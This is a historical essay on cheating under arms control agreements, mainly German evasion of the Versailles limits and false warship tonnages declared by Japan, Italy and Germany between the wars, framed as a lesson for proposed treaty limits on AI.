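# Cheating on Arms Control Agreements: What Violators Gained and What It Suggests for Limits on AI

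## What counts as cheating on an arms control agreement, and why is it feared?

In an arms control agreement, states accept limits on their weapons or armed forces. Larsen, introducing a book on the subject, includes any agreement to regulate some aspect of military capability, such as the location, amount, readiness or type of forces. The practice is older than the twentieth century, but its modern record begins with the settlement after the First World War. From 1919 onwards, many states accepted limits, claimed to observe them and secretly broke them. A government that gives up weapons while its rival secretly keeps them may become the weaker party without knowing it. Critics of proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty now raise the same worry.

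Parties to an arms control agreement start with some suspicion of each other because they seldom want the same thing from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that successful agreements served more than one at once. A state that signed partly for advantage has reason to think its partner did too.

### What the agreements forbid

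Burns's *Arms Control and Disarmament* sorts the techniques of arms control into six groups, some of which (demilitarised zones, the laws of war) play little part in the history of cheating. Many agreements cap numbers. The Rush-Bagot Agreement of 1817 allowed Britain and the United States one warship each on Lake Ontario, limited to a hundred tons and one cannon, and the Washington naval treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Other agreements ban a type of weapon, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did with a class of American and Soviet missiles. Others restrict tests, as a 1963 treaty did by banning American, British and Soviet nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire them. A single treaty can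 combine several of these obligations. The Treaty of Versailles (1919), for example, limited the number of German troops, demilitarised certain zones and forbade Germany to manufacture military aircraft, submarines and tanks.

A breach is easier to prove under a ban than under a cap. A single forbidden item proves that a ban has been broken, but someone has to count the items to show that a cap has been exceeded, and a few extra may pass as an error.

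### How the parties check

Verification means judging, from monitoring, declarations and inspections, whether a party complies. Washington and Moscow at first verified their nuclear treaties by "national technical means", each side's own satellites and other remote sensors, and later treaties added data exchanges and on-site inspections (Podvig and Woolf 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*). Satellites can count missile silos and find construction sites, but they cannot show what happens inside a factory. Opponents of SALT II, a treaty on strategic missiles and bombers that the two powers signed in 1979 but that never came into force, emphasized this limit. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, attributed the difficulty of verifying the treaty to the characteristics of particular weapons, the treaty's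 provisions and the limits of surveillance without inspectors on the ground.

No court rules on compliance with these bilateral treaties, so each party analyses the evidence and decides for itself whether the other complies. A party with doubts can take them to a joint commission, where experts explain odd-looking activities or adjust procedures. If that fails, it can go to political leaders or, in extreme cases, leave the treaty. Multilateral treaties more often rely on a standing organisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the best known system, called safeguards, which uses declarations and inspections to check that states do not use nuclear material for weapons.

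Someone has to exercise judgement under either arrangement, because both the data and the treaty may be ambiguous. Podvig and Woolf trace many of the early American and Soviet disputes to vague wording, and they acknowledge that political considerations sometimes decide an assessment that looks technical. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Lipson quotes, described what a government should hope to get from this process: "What one wants is grounds for confidence, evidence that confidence is justified."

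From the 1970s, the two superpowers tried to design treaties that would let each detect militarily significant violations, rather than every violation, in time to respond and offset the danger. Paul Nitze, an adviser and negotiator in the Reagan administration, defended the INF Treaty on that ground before the Senate in 1988. He said he had high but not perfect confidence that the United States would get some sign if the Soviet Union deployed a militarily meaningful force for any length of time.

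In that standard, military significance is how much a violation changes what the violator could do in a war or a crisis, and detection is timely if it comes early enough for the other parties to respond before the violation changes the balance of power. Both depend on the forces the rivals already have. A hundred hidden missiles would matter a great deal if each state had two hundred, but hardly at all if each had ten thousand. Podvig and Woolf argue that some Cold War treaties merely ratified forces that both sides had probably meant to build anyway, so exceeding the limits would likely have brought little military benefit. They add that neither side would have ignored even a small violation. A minor breach still raises the question of what else the violator is doing.

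### Cheating and its neighbours

International relations theorists often use "cheating" to mean any breach of a promise. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, notes that the word usually implies unobserved non-compliance, though a state can also cheat openly. For studying history, it is more useful to define cheating narrowly, as secretly doing what an agreement in force forbids while claiming to comply. The Soviet Union did this when it joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons but kept developing them in secret.

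Evasion means getting around a limit through loopholes, foreign partners or convertible designs, whether or not the state breaks the treaty's text. The Washington treaty of 1922 treated warships above 10,000 tons as capital ships and restricted them tightly. Burns recounts that admirals then rushed to build cruisers just below that threshold. This complied with the text but started a new naval race.

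Withdrawal is lawful where the treaty provides for it. Japan demanded naval parity in the mid-1930s, and when Britain and the United States refused, it gave notice and left the system. The other powers therefore knew about Japan's decision and that the limits would end on 31 December 1936.

Breakout is a fast expansion beyond a limit, either openly or after leaving the agreement, and often from a base the state has prepared in advance. Germany broke out in March 1935, when it announced that it had an air force and would bring back conscription, both in defiance of the Treaty of Versailles. The drafters of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred the superpowers from defending their whole territory against missiles, tried to make breakout harder. Because large radars take years to build, the treaty confined early-warning radars to the edge of each country, facing outward,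 where they could not track missiles overhead or guide interceptors. A party that left the treaty would still have had much of the slow work to do, and the other side's satellites could have seen it.

These categories overlap. Preparing for breakout is itself cheating if the agreement forbids the preparations and the state conceals them. If the agreement does not mention them, it is at most evasion. The difference that matters to a rival is that a notice of withdrawal gives it warning, while successful cheating does not.

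### Why realists expect cheating to be dangerous

Realism is the school of thought that explains international politics by states' competition for power. Mearsheimer builds it from five assumptions: no government stands above states; every state has some capacity to attack others; no state can be certain of another's intentions; states want above all to survive; and they think strategically about how to survive, though sometimes with poor information. He argues that such states can cooperate, but are reluctant to because they worry that a rival will gain more from an agreement and turn that advantage into military power, and because they fear that the other side will cheat.

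Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, analyses the fear with a simple game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two states chooses whether to cooperate (C), here by keeping to the limits, or to defect (D), by cheating. With a state's own move written first, it ranks the four possible outcomes

DC > CC > DD > CD.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side's best outcome is to cheat while the other complies, and its worst is to comply while the other cheats. Cheating is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both cheat, and both do worse than if they had complied. In the Stag Hunt, another game that Jervis uses, each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome but may still cheat for fear that the other will.

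States can escape the Prisoner's Dilemma if they expect to deal with each other again. Each can cooperate when the other cooperates and cheat when the other cheats (a strategy called tit-for-tat), so a state that cheats risks losing future cooperation. Liberal institutionalists, a rival school that Mearsheimer was criticising, used this reasoning to explain how states sustain agreements on trade and the environment. They argued that international institutions help by bringing the parties together repeatedly and by giving victims early warning of cheating.

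Lipson explains why tit-for-tat is less reliable in military affairs. Under tit-for-tat, the victim accepts one bad round for the sake of better ones later. A country that loses a year of exports to its partner's hidden subsidy can retaliate the following year, but a country that loses a war might be destroyed before it can retaliate. Mearsheimer takes up Lipson's phrases "special peril of defection" and "swift, decisive defection", and explains that weapons allow rapid shifts in the balance of power, which can give the cheating state a chance to inflict a decisive defeat. *Security regimes* (Jervis, 1982) examines whether states can sustain rules of mutual restraint in security, and lists related reasons why this is harder than in economics. Security concerns are competitive by nature, the problems are unforgiving, and a state has trouble working out how much security it has or needs. Jervis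 does find one security regime that worked, the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers held back because they expected the others to do the same.

At full strength, the argument rests on four premises.

A state can hide its cheating. This is plausible on realist assumptions, under which potential adversaries have every incentive to misrepresent their strength and conceal their aims. Partial concealment may be enough if it keeps the evidence ambiguous while other governments argue over what it means.

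The cheating yields a large gain, which for a realist means large relative to rivals' forces. It also leaves an honest rival worse off than it would have been without a treaty, because that rival has forgone weapons it might otherwise have built.

Secrecy is dangerous mainly because it lets a violator gain an advantage before its rivals can respond. A government that discovers the cheating in time can rearm, look for allies or threaten force. It then faces an arms race, which is unpleasant but familiar.

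The victim of military cheating cannot undo the loss. If it could recover its position afterwards, even at great expense, the threat of retaliation would deter military cheating much as it deters economic cheating.

The conclusion follows only if all of these premises hold. Hidden work that adds little to a large arsenal is a nuisance, and if it adds a great deal but takes fifteen years, the other side has that long to notice or to grow stronger for reasons of its own. When all the premises hold, the cheat has what strategists call a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or coerce rivals before they can restore the balance. Military significance requires far less. A few dozen secret submarines are significant if they would make a blockade more damaging, but they are decisive only if they would starve the enemy or force it to give in before it could build escorts.

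Jervis takes the fear of exploitation seriously but doubts that its premises always hold. In his 1978 article he writes that some states "can afford to be cheated" because they are large, hard to invade, or impossible to destroy by surprise. They have time and some room for error, so they need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor on the Continent had shown its intentions, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. Officials within one government can also disagree about how much margin their country has. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time, while supporters thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Soviets had the weapon first. Jervis adds that an advantage in arms is worth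 little to a state that cannot use it to make political gains, such as territory.

Lipson accepted that such comfortable situations exist but thought them more common in economic affairs than in military ones. Mearsheimer accepts that rivals can make deals that satisfy their concerns about cheating, and cites the superpowers' Cold War treaties as an example. Nobody in this debate denies that states cheat, or that a violation that was fast and well hidden enough could be fatal. They disagree about how often real violations come close to being that dangerous. Theory cannot settle this, because the answer depends on the weapon, the geography and the sizes of the forces involved.

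### Four questions to ask of each case

The total that a violator secretly produced is a poor guide to its gain unless it is compared with what its rivals had and with what the violator could have built within the limits. The comparison also has to distinguish weapons ready for use from designs, trained staff and half-finished plants.

How long a violation stayed hidden is often unclear, because an intelligence service may suspect it years before its government is sure, and the government may be sure for years before it accuses anyone. Violations that nobody discovered are necessarily missing from the record, so the known cases may make concealment look harder than it is.

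A violator might fight with the weapons it gained, threaten others with them, trade them away in a negotiation or leave them in storage. Realists fear the uses that change who wins a war or who yields in a crisis. A capability that never affected either is weak evidence for their view, however alarming it looked when it was discovered.

A government caught cheating may face sanctions, military attack, the rearmament of rivals or the loss of the agreement itself, or it may face almost no consequences. The strategist Fred Iklé asked in 1961 what would follow detection. Anyone judging whether cheating is worthwhile has to answer that question, since a government that expects no penalty has little reason to fear inspectors.

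## What did Germany gain by evading the limits of 1919 and 1935?

The German case seems to support the fear of cheating better than any other. Germany accepted severe limits on its forces in 1919, evaded or secretly broke many of them for fifteen years, and had conquered much of Europe a little over five years after it stopped hiding. Testing whether the secret work made these conquests possible means separating what Germany had when it came into the open from what it built afterwards.

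### The limits and the inspectors

The Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 men, abolished conscription and the General Staff, and banned tanks, heavy artillery and military aircraft. Enlisted men had to serve for twelve years and officers for twenty-five, to stop the army from building up a trained reserve through rapid turnover. The navy kept 15,000 men and six old battleships. Under the clauses printed in the State Department's annotated *Section II.—Naval clauses*, Germany could normally replace a battleship only after twenty years, and only with an armoured ship of no more than 10,000 tons. It could not have submarines, "even for commercial purposes".

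Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, for the army, navy and air force, supervised Germany's disarmament, and Germany paid for them. Their inspectors had the right to go anywhere in the country as often as they liked. The Allies then weakened this right by letting the German army set up a liaison office to coordinate the visits. *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018), a study of the German air force published in a CIA journal, reports that German officials were shocked to be given this opportunity and used it to obstruct the inspectors whenever they could. The commissions carried out more than 800 inspections in six weeks in the autumn of 1924, but many of the sites had been warned, and some of the tips were worthless, such as a rumour that baby carriages could be reassembled into machine guns.

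Inspection backed by threats still achieved a good deal. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), the fullest recent account in English, finds that the German army destroyed nearly all its tanks, armoured cars and heavy guns, and that Germany met most Allied demands in 1920, when Britain and France threatened to occupy more of its territory. The study is from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American research institute sceptical of arms control.

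Britain and France could not keep up enforcement. Many in Britain came to think the treaty too harsh, and the British government worried more about communism and French dominance than about the German army. France wanted strict enforcement but, after occupying the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, felt unable to act without Britain. In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its General Staff, was training volunteers and held excess equipment. Most of these complaints were still unresolved when the Allies withdrew the military commission on 31 January 1927. According to Gordon, the commission's final report stated that Germany had never intended to disarm.

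The other two commissions ended much earlier. According to the State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, the air commission ended in March 1922, though a smaller committee stayed until 1926, and the naval commission ended in September 1924. The League of Nations inherited the task of investigating German compliance and, according to Koch and colleagues, "did precisely nothing".

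### Design offices, flying schools and hidden money

Much of the forbidden work took place outside Germany, where the inspectors could not go. In 1922 German shipyards, with the navy's support, opened a submarine design bureau in the Netherlands, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS). The bureau sold designs to foreign navies, and boats built to those designs in Finland and Spain served as prototypes for later German submarines. German crews ran sea trials on several of the boats, so both sailors and shipbuilders gained experience. A secret history that the German navy printed in 1937, which Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project has catalogued, covers construction abroad between 1927 and 1931.

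It is debatable whether this broke the treaty. Article 191 prohibited building or acquiring submarines "in Germany", so, read literally, designing them for Finland in an office in The Hague evaded the ban without violating it. The navy later did violate it by smuggling frames and parts into its base at Kiel, where by 1934 twelve submarines needed only to be assembled.

The army and the future air force relied on the Soviet Union. After the two countries signed the Treaty of Rapallo in 1922, they secretly agreed to set up a flying school at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, and later a tank school, known as Kama, near Kazan. The German army formally discharged officers while they trained at Lipetsk, flew aircraft there disguised as mail planes, and had a customs office at the base so that parts could bypass the usual ports. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at Lipetsk,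 and every German aircraft manufacturer tested prototypes there. In Germany, designers from the arms firm Krupp worked under a false name on a family of tanks listed in the paperwork as tractors.

Some of the activities that most helped German aviation were legal. The state airline Lufthansa trained crews, and a 1926 agreement let Germany build fast aircraft for air shows and speed records. Gordon traces the designs tested at Lipetsk to these aircraft. In the army, the long terms of service that the Allies had imposed produced a small force of highly trained professionals who could later lead a much larger one.

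All this needed money that parliament had not knowingly approved. The Defence Ministry padded its public budget and diverted the surplus. The navy also had a secret fund under Captain Walter Lohmann, who put some of it into private companies, partly as cover and partly in the hope of profit. One of them, the film company Phoebus, got into financial trouble. A Berlin newspaper exposed the dealings in August 1927, and the defence minister, Otto Gessler, resigned the following January. After the scandal, the government continued the secret spending but supervised it more closely.

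The Lohmann affair was the second public revelation in a year. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, had described the army's evasions to the German parliament in detail, including its dealings with the Soviet Union. Koch and colleagues note that the Allies had long known all of this except the Soviet connection. The Allies still withdrew their inspectors on schedule in January 1927.

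### The agreement of 1935 and the false tonnages

When Hitler announced conscription and an air force in March 1935, Britain, France and Italy protested jointly. Three months later Britain made a separate deal with Germany, the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935. It allowed Germany up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage in each category of warship except submarines, for which the limit was 45 per cent. Germany could exceed the submarine limit after giving notice and discussing it with Britain. For the two signatories, the naval clauses of Versailles no longer applied. Germany commissioned its first new submarine, U-1, eleven days after the signing, which would have been impossible without the parts already stored at Kiel.

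The agreement replaced limits that Germany had been forced to accept with limits it had asked for. Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, testified at the Nuremberg trials that Hitler had wanted a fixed ratio to show that he accepted British naval dominance. Germany still falsified its reports. In November 1935 its naval attaché in London told the Admiralty that two ships under construction, the later Scharnhorst and Gneisenau, had a standard displacement of 26,000 tons each, according to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025). The notification also said that work had begun in February 1934, when the Versailles ceiling of 10,000 tons was still in force.

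The true tonnages of several ships come from German navy notes of February 1938, which compared them with the tonnages reported to Britain. Prosecutors at Nuremberg read the numbers aloud in court, as the trial transcript on the PHDN website shows. For the Deutschland class, the three "pocket battleships" that Germany built under Versailles, the figures are modern estimates of the first ship's tonnage, and they vary.

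| Ship | Declared standard displacement (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutschland | 10,000 | about 10,600 to 11,700 | 6 to 17% |
| Scharnhorst | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| Bismarck | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |

The Deutschland exceeded the limit by little enough that the State Department's notes still describe the class as within it. Its designers saved weight by welding the hull, among other methods, and used the saving for armour and guns. The last ship of the class, Admiral Graf Spee, displaced a little over 12,000 tons. Weight can increase in this way as a design develops. That explanation seems less likely for the later ships, because the navy's notes put the understatement at 20 per cent for both classes, and the excess was the same for a still larger type that Germany never finished. Such a regular gap suggests that the navy reported a fixed fraction of the real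 figure.

Raeder said that navies customarily announce new types as late as possible. In testimony quoted on the Battleship Bismarck Website, he added that Hitler did not want to endanger the talks with Britain and so had at first approved a smaller version of Scharnhorst. That might excuse a late announcement, but it does not explain why the announcement was false.

### Why the Admiralty believed the figures

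Nobody can tell a ship's standard displacement by looking at it at sea without knowing what is on board, because the figure excludes fuel and reserve feed water. According to data on Bismarck at NavWeaps, a naval reference site, each extra foot of draught (the depth of hull below the waterline) between loading conditions corresponded to about 1,800 tons. The understatement of 6,700 tons therefore came to less than four feet of draught on a hull almost 800 feet long. No inspector had the right to go aboard and take measurements.

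The Admiralty also had an innocent explanation for Bismarck's dimensions. The ship was unusually broad, and Germany had declared a shallow draught. British planners took this to mean that Germany had designed the ship for the Baltic, with the Soviet Union in mind.

Some people suspected at the time that Germany was cheating. The historian Joseph Maiolo's 1996 article on Admiralty technical intelligence, "I Believe the Hun is Cheating", takes its title from a remark of the period. But acting on that suspicion would have put at risk an agreement that Britain valued for other reasons. Maiolo's *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, 1933–39* argues that the Admiralty's interest in naval diplomacy with Hitler was far more rational than earlier historians had allowed. Eugene Rasor's bibliography summarises one of his conclusions as being that Hitler ignored his naval staff, which worked to Britain's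 advantage. A Germany that spent its steel on a few battleships, within a known ratio, was arguably easier for the Royal Navy to deal with than one that put everything into submarines and commerce raiders. On that view, the exact weight of each battleship mattered less than the kind of fleet Germany was building.

Germany gained little by giving a false figure for Bismarck's size. The 1935 agreement set only total tonnages for each category of ship. A second Anglo-German agreement, in 1937, limited the size of individual ships, with a maximum of 35,000 tons for battleships. In June 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised that limit to 45,000 tons because of Japanese building, and Britain signed a matching protocol with Germany. By the time Bismarck was launched in February 1939, the rules allowed a ship of its true size. Cheating had given Germany a head start of about two years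 on a bigger design, while Britain was still building its own new battleships to the lower limit. The extra weight made Bismarck better protected than most foreign rivals, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's page on the ship. On its only combat voyage, in May 1941, Bismarck sank the British battlecruiser Hood, and British forces sank Bismarck three days later.

Submarines may have been a more serious breach. The German naval historians Assmann and Gladisch, cited in the judgment quoted on PHDN, wrote that submarines were probably where Germany had kept least to the agreement. Raeder, cross-examined on the passage, said Assmann was wrong. The dispute is hard to settle from totals alone, because the agreement let Germany exceed 45 per cent after giving notice, and Germany gave notice at the end of 1938.

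### What Germany had, and when

In September 1933, eight months into Hitler's rule, the German navy drew up a confidential list of its own breaches of Versailles. The first breach listed was that it held 3,675 mines when the Allies had allowed 1,565.

According to the Nuremberg Trials Project's transcript, Raeder's lawyer told the court that the breaches were ultimately "small matters." It was his job to play them down, but two thousand surplus mines would not have worried the Royal Navy for long.

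By March 1935 Germany had more to hide. Krupp had orders to deliver 750 tanks by that month, and the air force was expanding under civilian cover. Hitler announced an army of 36 divisions and 500,000 men, but most of the units had still to be raised. He also declared the air force superior to Britain's, but it was partly for show. Gordon describes mass flypasts of transport aircraft painted to look like new bombers, alongside modern fighters that still lacked suitable weapons.

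Secret spending also grew. In the years after the inspectors left, the aviation office had a secret budget of 10 million reichsmarks. In 1936, Germany spent over three billion through its secret "black" budget, compared with about 340 million through the published one. The 10 million covers only one office, so it is not directly comparable with the 1936 total, but the difference is large enough to leave little doubt that most of the rearmament took place in the later period. By 1936 Hitler had stopped denying that Germany was rearming, though he still hid the cost.

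At sea, even open rearmament was slow. In early 1938, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Neither Navy Was Ready* (1981), Britain and France had eighteen battleships and Germany had none in service except three pocket battleships, which the article ranks as little more than cruisers. When war began in September 1939, Germany had 57 submarines, about half of them small coastal boats. Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, thought he needed 300 to defeat Britain. At most a dozen of the 57 could have come from the parts hidden at Kiel. Raeder wrote in 1940 that Hitler had hoped to put off the conflict with Britain until 1944 or 1945, when the fleet would have been far stronger.

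### A head start or a free hand?

One reading of this record is that the secret work saved Germany years. Koch and colleagues hold that the violations committed under the Weimar Republic, the democratic state that Hitler destroyed in 1933, together laid the foundations for his military buildup. They rely heavily on Barton Whaley, a scholar of deception who traced the programme from hidden research to hidden production and finally to bluff in *Covert German Rearmament, 1919–1939* (1984). In *German Rearmament and the West, 1932–1933* (1979), Edward Bennett likewise rejects the idea that Hitler's arrival marked a radical break, since the army had made its plans before he took office.

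A preface to the navy's secret history, reproduced in the PHDN transcript, claimed that the navy's officers had created "the primary condition for a later rearmament". The book was written to honour the men involved, which was a strong reason to make their work sound important.

The argument is strongest for things that take a long time to acquire but little space to hide, such as tested designs and experienced instructors. A small submarine tested in Finland in 1933 was the pattern for U-1 and its sister boats. Without it, Germany would have had to design, build and test a prototype after June 1935 before it could safely order a series, which might have taken two or three years. Lipetsk probably saved the air force time too, by keeping a generation of pilots and engineers in practice. Whaley's larger claims for the air force concern Germany's later and much less secret intervention in the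 Spanish Civil War. He credited it with giving Germany more than 14,000 pilots with combat experience, but that number must include ground crews and other troops, since Germany sent fewer than 20,000 men in all.

The other reading is that Germany's gains came almost entirely from open rearmament and Allied inaction. Even the NIPP study, whose recommendations include "verify but still don't trust", says that none of the Weimar violations had a dramatic military effect by itself. Saving two or three years on submarine design was useful, but after four years of open building, Germany still went to war with a fifth of the boats Dönitz wanted. By then it was short of shipyard capacity, steel and time, which a hidden design office could not supply.

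The Allies also had warning while Germany was still weak, from their own inspectors' reports, a speech in the German parliament and a newspaper scandal. In February 1935, a month before Hitler's announcements, Britain and France offered him a new treaty with equal force limits. In March 1936 he sent an undermanned force into the Rhineland, the border region that Versailles had demilitarised. Koch and colleagues report a consensus among historians that British or French troops could have driven it out quickly. France would not act without Britain, and Britain passed the matter to the League of Nations.

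This is hard to reconcile with the realist fear of secrecy, since Britain and France had time to respond. They lacked agreement on whether German rearmament was worth fighting over, and better intelligence would not necessarily have produced it. The second reading therefore explains more of the outcome, although the first is right about designs and trained men.

Secrecy also helped Germany when Hitler began to exaggerate its strength, because years of concealment had left foreign governments without a reliable baseline for judging his claims. Gordon observes that British estimates of German air power went from too low to too high within months. German officials showed visitors a fast bomber that they had built by hand and could not mass-produce to the same standard. They let the American aviator Charles Lindbergh tour their factories and fly their aircraft, and he told Allied officials that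 military action against Germany would be foolhardy. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, took that assessment with him to the Munich conference in 1938, where Britain and France agreed to let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia.

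## What did Japan gain by exceeding the naval treaty limits?

Japan was one of the victors of 1919 and negotiated its own arms limits, unlike Germany, which had limits imposed on it. In 1922 and 1930 Japan signed naval treaties that capped its fleet below those of Britain and the United States. Many of its officers resented these limits. They were planning for a possible war with the United States and wanted at least 70 per cent of the American navy's tonnage, but in battleships they got 60 per cent. The navy tried to make up the difference by both lawful and unlawful means.

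### The limits, and who checked them

The Washington treaty, printed as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and, separately, of aircraft carriers for each of five powers. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Other warships, apart from carriers, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches. In return for accepting lower caps than Britain and the United States, Japan got their promise to build no new bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japan made a similar promise about its own islands, and Americans later accused it of secretly fortifying some of them.

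The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, which made the cruiser race that followed possible. The London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, addressed this by setting totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also allowed the United States eighteen heavy cruisers (those with guns above 6.1 inches), Britain fifteen and Japan twelve. France and Italy did not accept these limits.

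| Category | United States (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers (1930) | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Neither treaty provided for inspection. Each government reported the standard displacement and main dimensions of its new ships, and the others had to trust those figures. When asked about Bismarck's tonnage, a British naval planner replied that the main safeguard was "the good faith of the signatories". *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a sceptical history from the same institute as Koch and colleagues' study, quotes his reply.

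### What the cruisers weighed

Japan seems to have respected the limits on its most powerful ships, at least at first. When it rebuilt the four battlecruisers of the Kongo class in the 1920s, it added protection under a clause that allowed up to 3,000 extra tons per ship. It didn't change the engines, so the ships became slower. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* says this work complied with the treaty. Japan's clearest violations were in its cruisers.

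Weapons and Warfare's *The Myoko Class*, a detailed account that gives no references, describes how the four ships of this class became too heavy. The designer, Hiraga Yuzuru, had persuaded the naval staff to leave out torpedoes, which he thought were as dangerous to the ship as to the enemy. The navy approved his design in August 1923 at exactly 10,000 tons. Its torpedo specialists then persuaded the staff to restore the tubes, and the staff also added guns and, later, living quarters. The staff calculated that the changes would add 500 metric tons and, since the design had no margin, knew that the ships would break the treaty.

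Nachi, the first ship completed, was about 1,000 metric tons heavier on trial than the revised design. Its standard displacement works out to about 11,250 tons. Roughly a third of the excess over the treaty limit was therefore deliberate, and the rest was a mistake. Japan still reported that the class complied.

Rikukaigun's *Takao class heavy cruisers* lists the next four ships, the Takao class, with a standard displacement of 9,850 tons and a trial displacement of 12,781. Japanese ships ran their trials with about two-thirds of their fuel, which was about 1,700 tons for this class. Subtracting that fuel leaves an estimated standard displacement of roughly 11,000 tons, which makes the listed 9,850 hard to believe.

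The Mogami class was a plainer case. By the time Japan laid down the first ship in 1931, it had used up its allowance of twelve heavy cruisers, so it armed the new ships with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each and counted them as light cruisers. It declared them at 8,500 tons, but its designers were aiming for about 9,500, and the finished ships were about 11,000. Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, calls them "probably the most egregious violators" of the tonnage limit.

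| Class (four ships each) | Declared standard displacement (tons) | Actual (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myoko | 10,000 | about 11,250 | about 12% |
| Takao | 9,850 | roughly 11,000 | about 12% |
| Mogami | 8,500 | about 11,000 | about 29% |

The false figure for Mogami let Japan plan more cruisers within its treaty limit. Japan had about 51,000 tons of its light cruiser allowance available for new ships, enough for six cruisers of 8,500 tons but only four of 11,000. It planned six, though it redesigned the last two as the Tone class and did not finish them until after the treaties had lapsed.

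### The cost of overloading

Japan also put more weapons on some small ships than they could safely carry, and sailors died in peacetime as a result. The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan designed a class of torpedo boats just below that size and gave them three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, close to the armament of a destroyer. This evaded the treaty's limits without breaking them, since the treaty allowed any number of such boats. But guns and torpedo tubes sit high on a ship, which makes it less stable. When a ship leans, the water pushes up harder on its lower side and tends to right it. Weight high on the ship weakens this effect, and with too much of it, a large wave can roll the ship over.

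In March 1934 one of the boats, Tomozuru, capsized in a storm off Sasebo, and 100 of its 113 crew died. The navy removed Fujimoto Kikuo, who had taken over from Hiraga as its leading designer, and reviewed the stability of its other ships. It replaced the guns on Tomozuru's class with lighter ones, removed half the torpedo tubes and added ballast.

Eighteen months later, in September 1935, a typhoon struck the Fourth Fleet during manoeuvres east of Japan. The waves tore the bows off two modern destroyers and damaged many other ships, including Mogami, which had been in service for two months. More than fifty men died. This time the main problem was structural strength, because designers had saved weight by using light structures and a good deal of welding, which Japanese yards had not yet mastered.

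The navy had to strengthen much of its fleet. It stiffened the Mogami class and fitted bulges along the sides, which eventually made the ships about two metres wider. The bulges and other changes reduced their top speed from 37 knots to about 35. This work also added weight, so some of the tonnage by which Japan exceeded the limits in the later 1930s was steel and ballast that only compensated for earlier overloading.

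According to Weapons and Warfare, the extra weight made the Myoko-class ships float almost four feet deeper than planned, leaving only six feet of the armour belt above the water amidships and one foot at the ends. The navy also ran the speed trials with the ships about 1,000 tons lighter than the prescribed condition, which gave its own commanders an inflated picture of the ships' speed. Even at that weight, only two of the four exceeded their design speed.

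### Italy and the others

Relative to the size of its fleet, Italy's cheating was at least comparable to Japan's. Its four Zara-class cruisers each displaced about 11,300 to 11,700 tons, above the 10,000-ton limit that applied to Italy under the Washington treaty. Its first two modern battleships, laid down in 1934 and declared at 35,000 tons, each displaced more than 40,000. Together the six ships exceeded the limits by about 17,000 tons.

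In August 1936 an explosion damaged the Italian cruiser Gorizia near Tangier, and it went to the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs. Staff there measured it in dry dock and found that it was well over the 10,000-ton limit. Britain did not complain publicly. A right to routinely examine ships in dock would probably have exposed the Japanese cruisers too, but it would not have obliged anyone to act.

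The United States stretched the rules at least once. It listed its carriers Lexington and Saratoga at 33,000 tons each, the most the treaty permitted, but left out about 3,000 tons of protection in each ship. It justified this with the clause that Japan had used for the Kongo class, which the treaty's drafters had written for refitting existing ships. Out of caution, however, the United States built its first treaty cruisers below the limit. Nachi was more than 2,000 tons heavier than Pensacola, partly because Pensacola, at 9,100 tons, was 900 tons under the limit.

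### Ships designed to be changed later

Japan gained more from its lawful preparations than from its overweight hulls. The London treaty classified cruisers by the guns they carried and did not forbid a navy to design them for larger guns. Japan designed the Mogami class so that its triple 6.1-inch turrets could be replaced with twin 8-inch ones, and from 1939, when no limit applied, it replaced them on all four ships. It also completed the two Tone-class ships with 8-inch guns. When war between Japan and the United States began in December 1941, each had eighteen heavy cruisers, though the treaty had allowed Japan only twelve.

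Japan had prepared in advance for its breakout from the treaty limits, but it hid only part of this work. The fifteen guns on each Mogami-class cruiser were visible to anyone, and the United States responded with the Brooklyn class, nine light cruisers with the same number of guns each.

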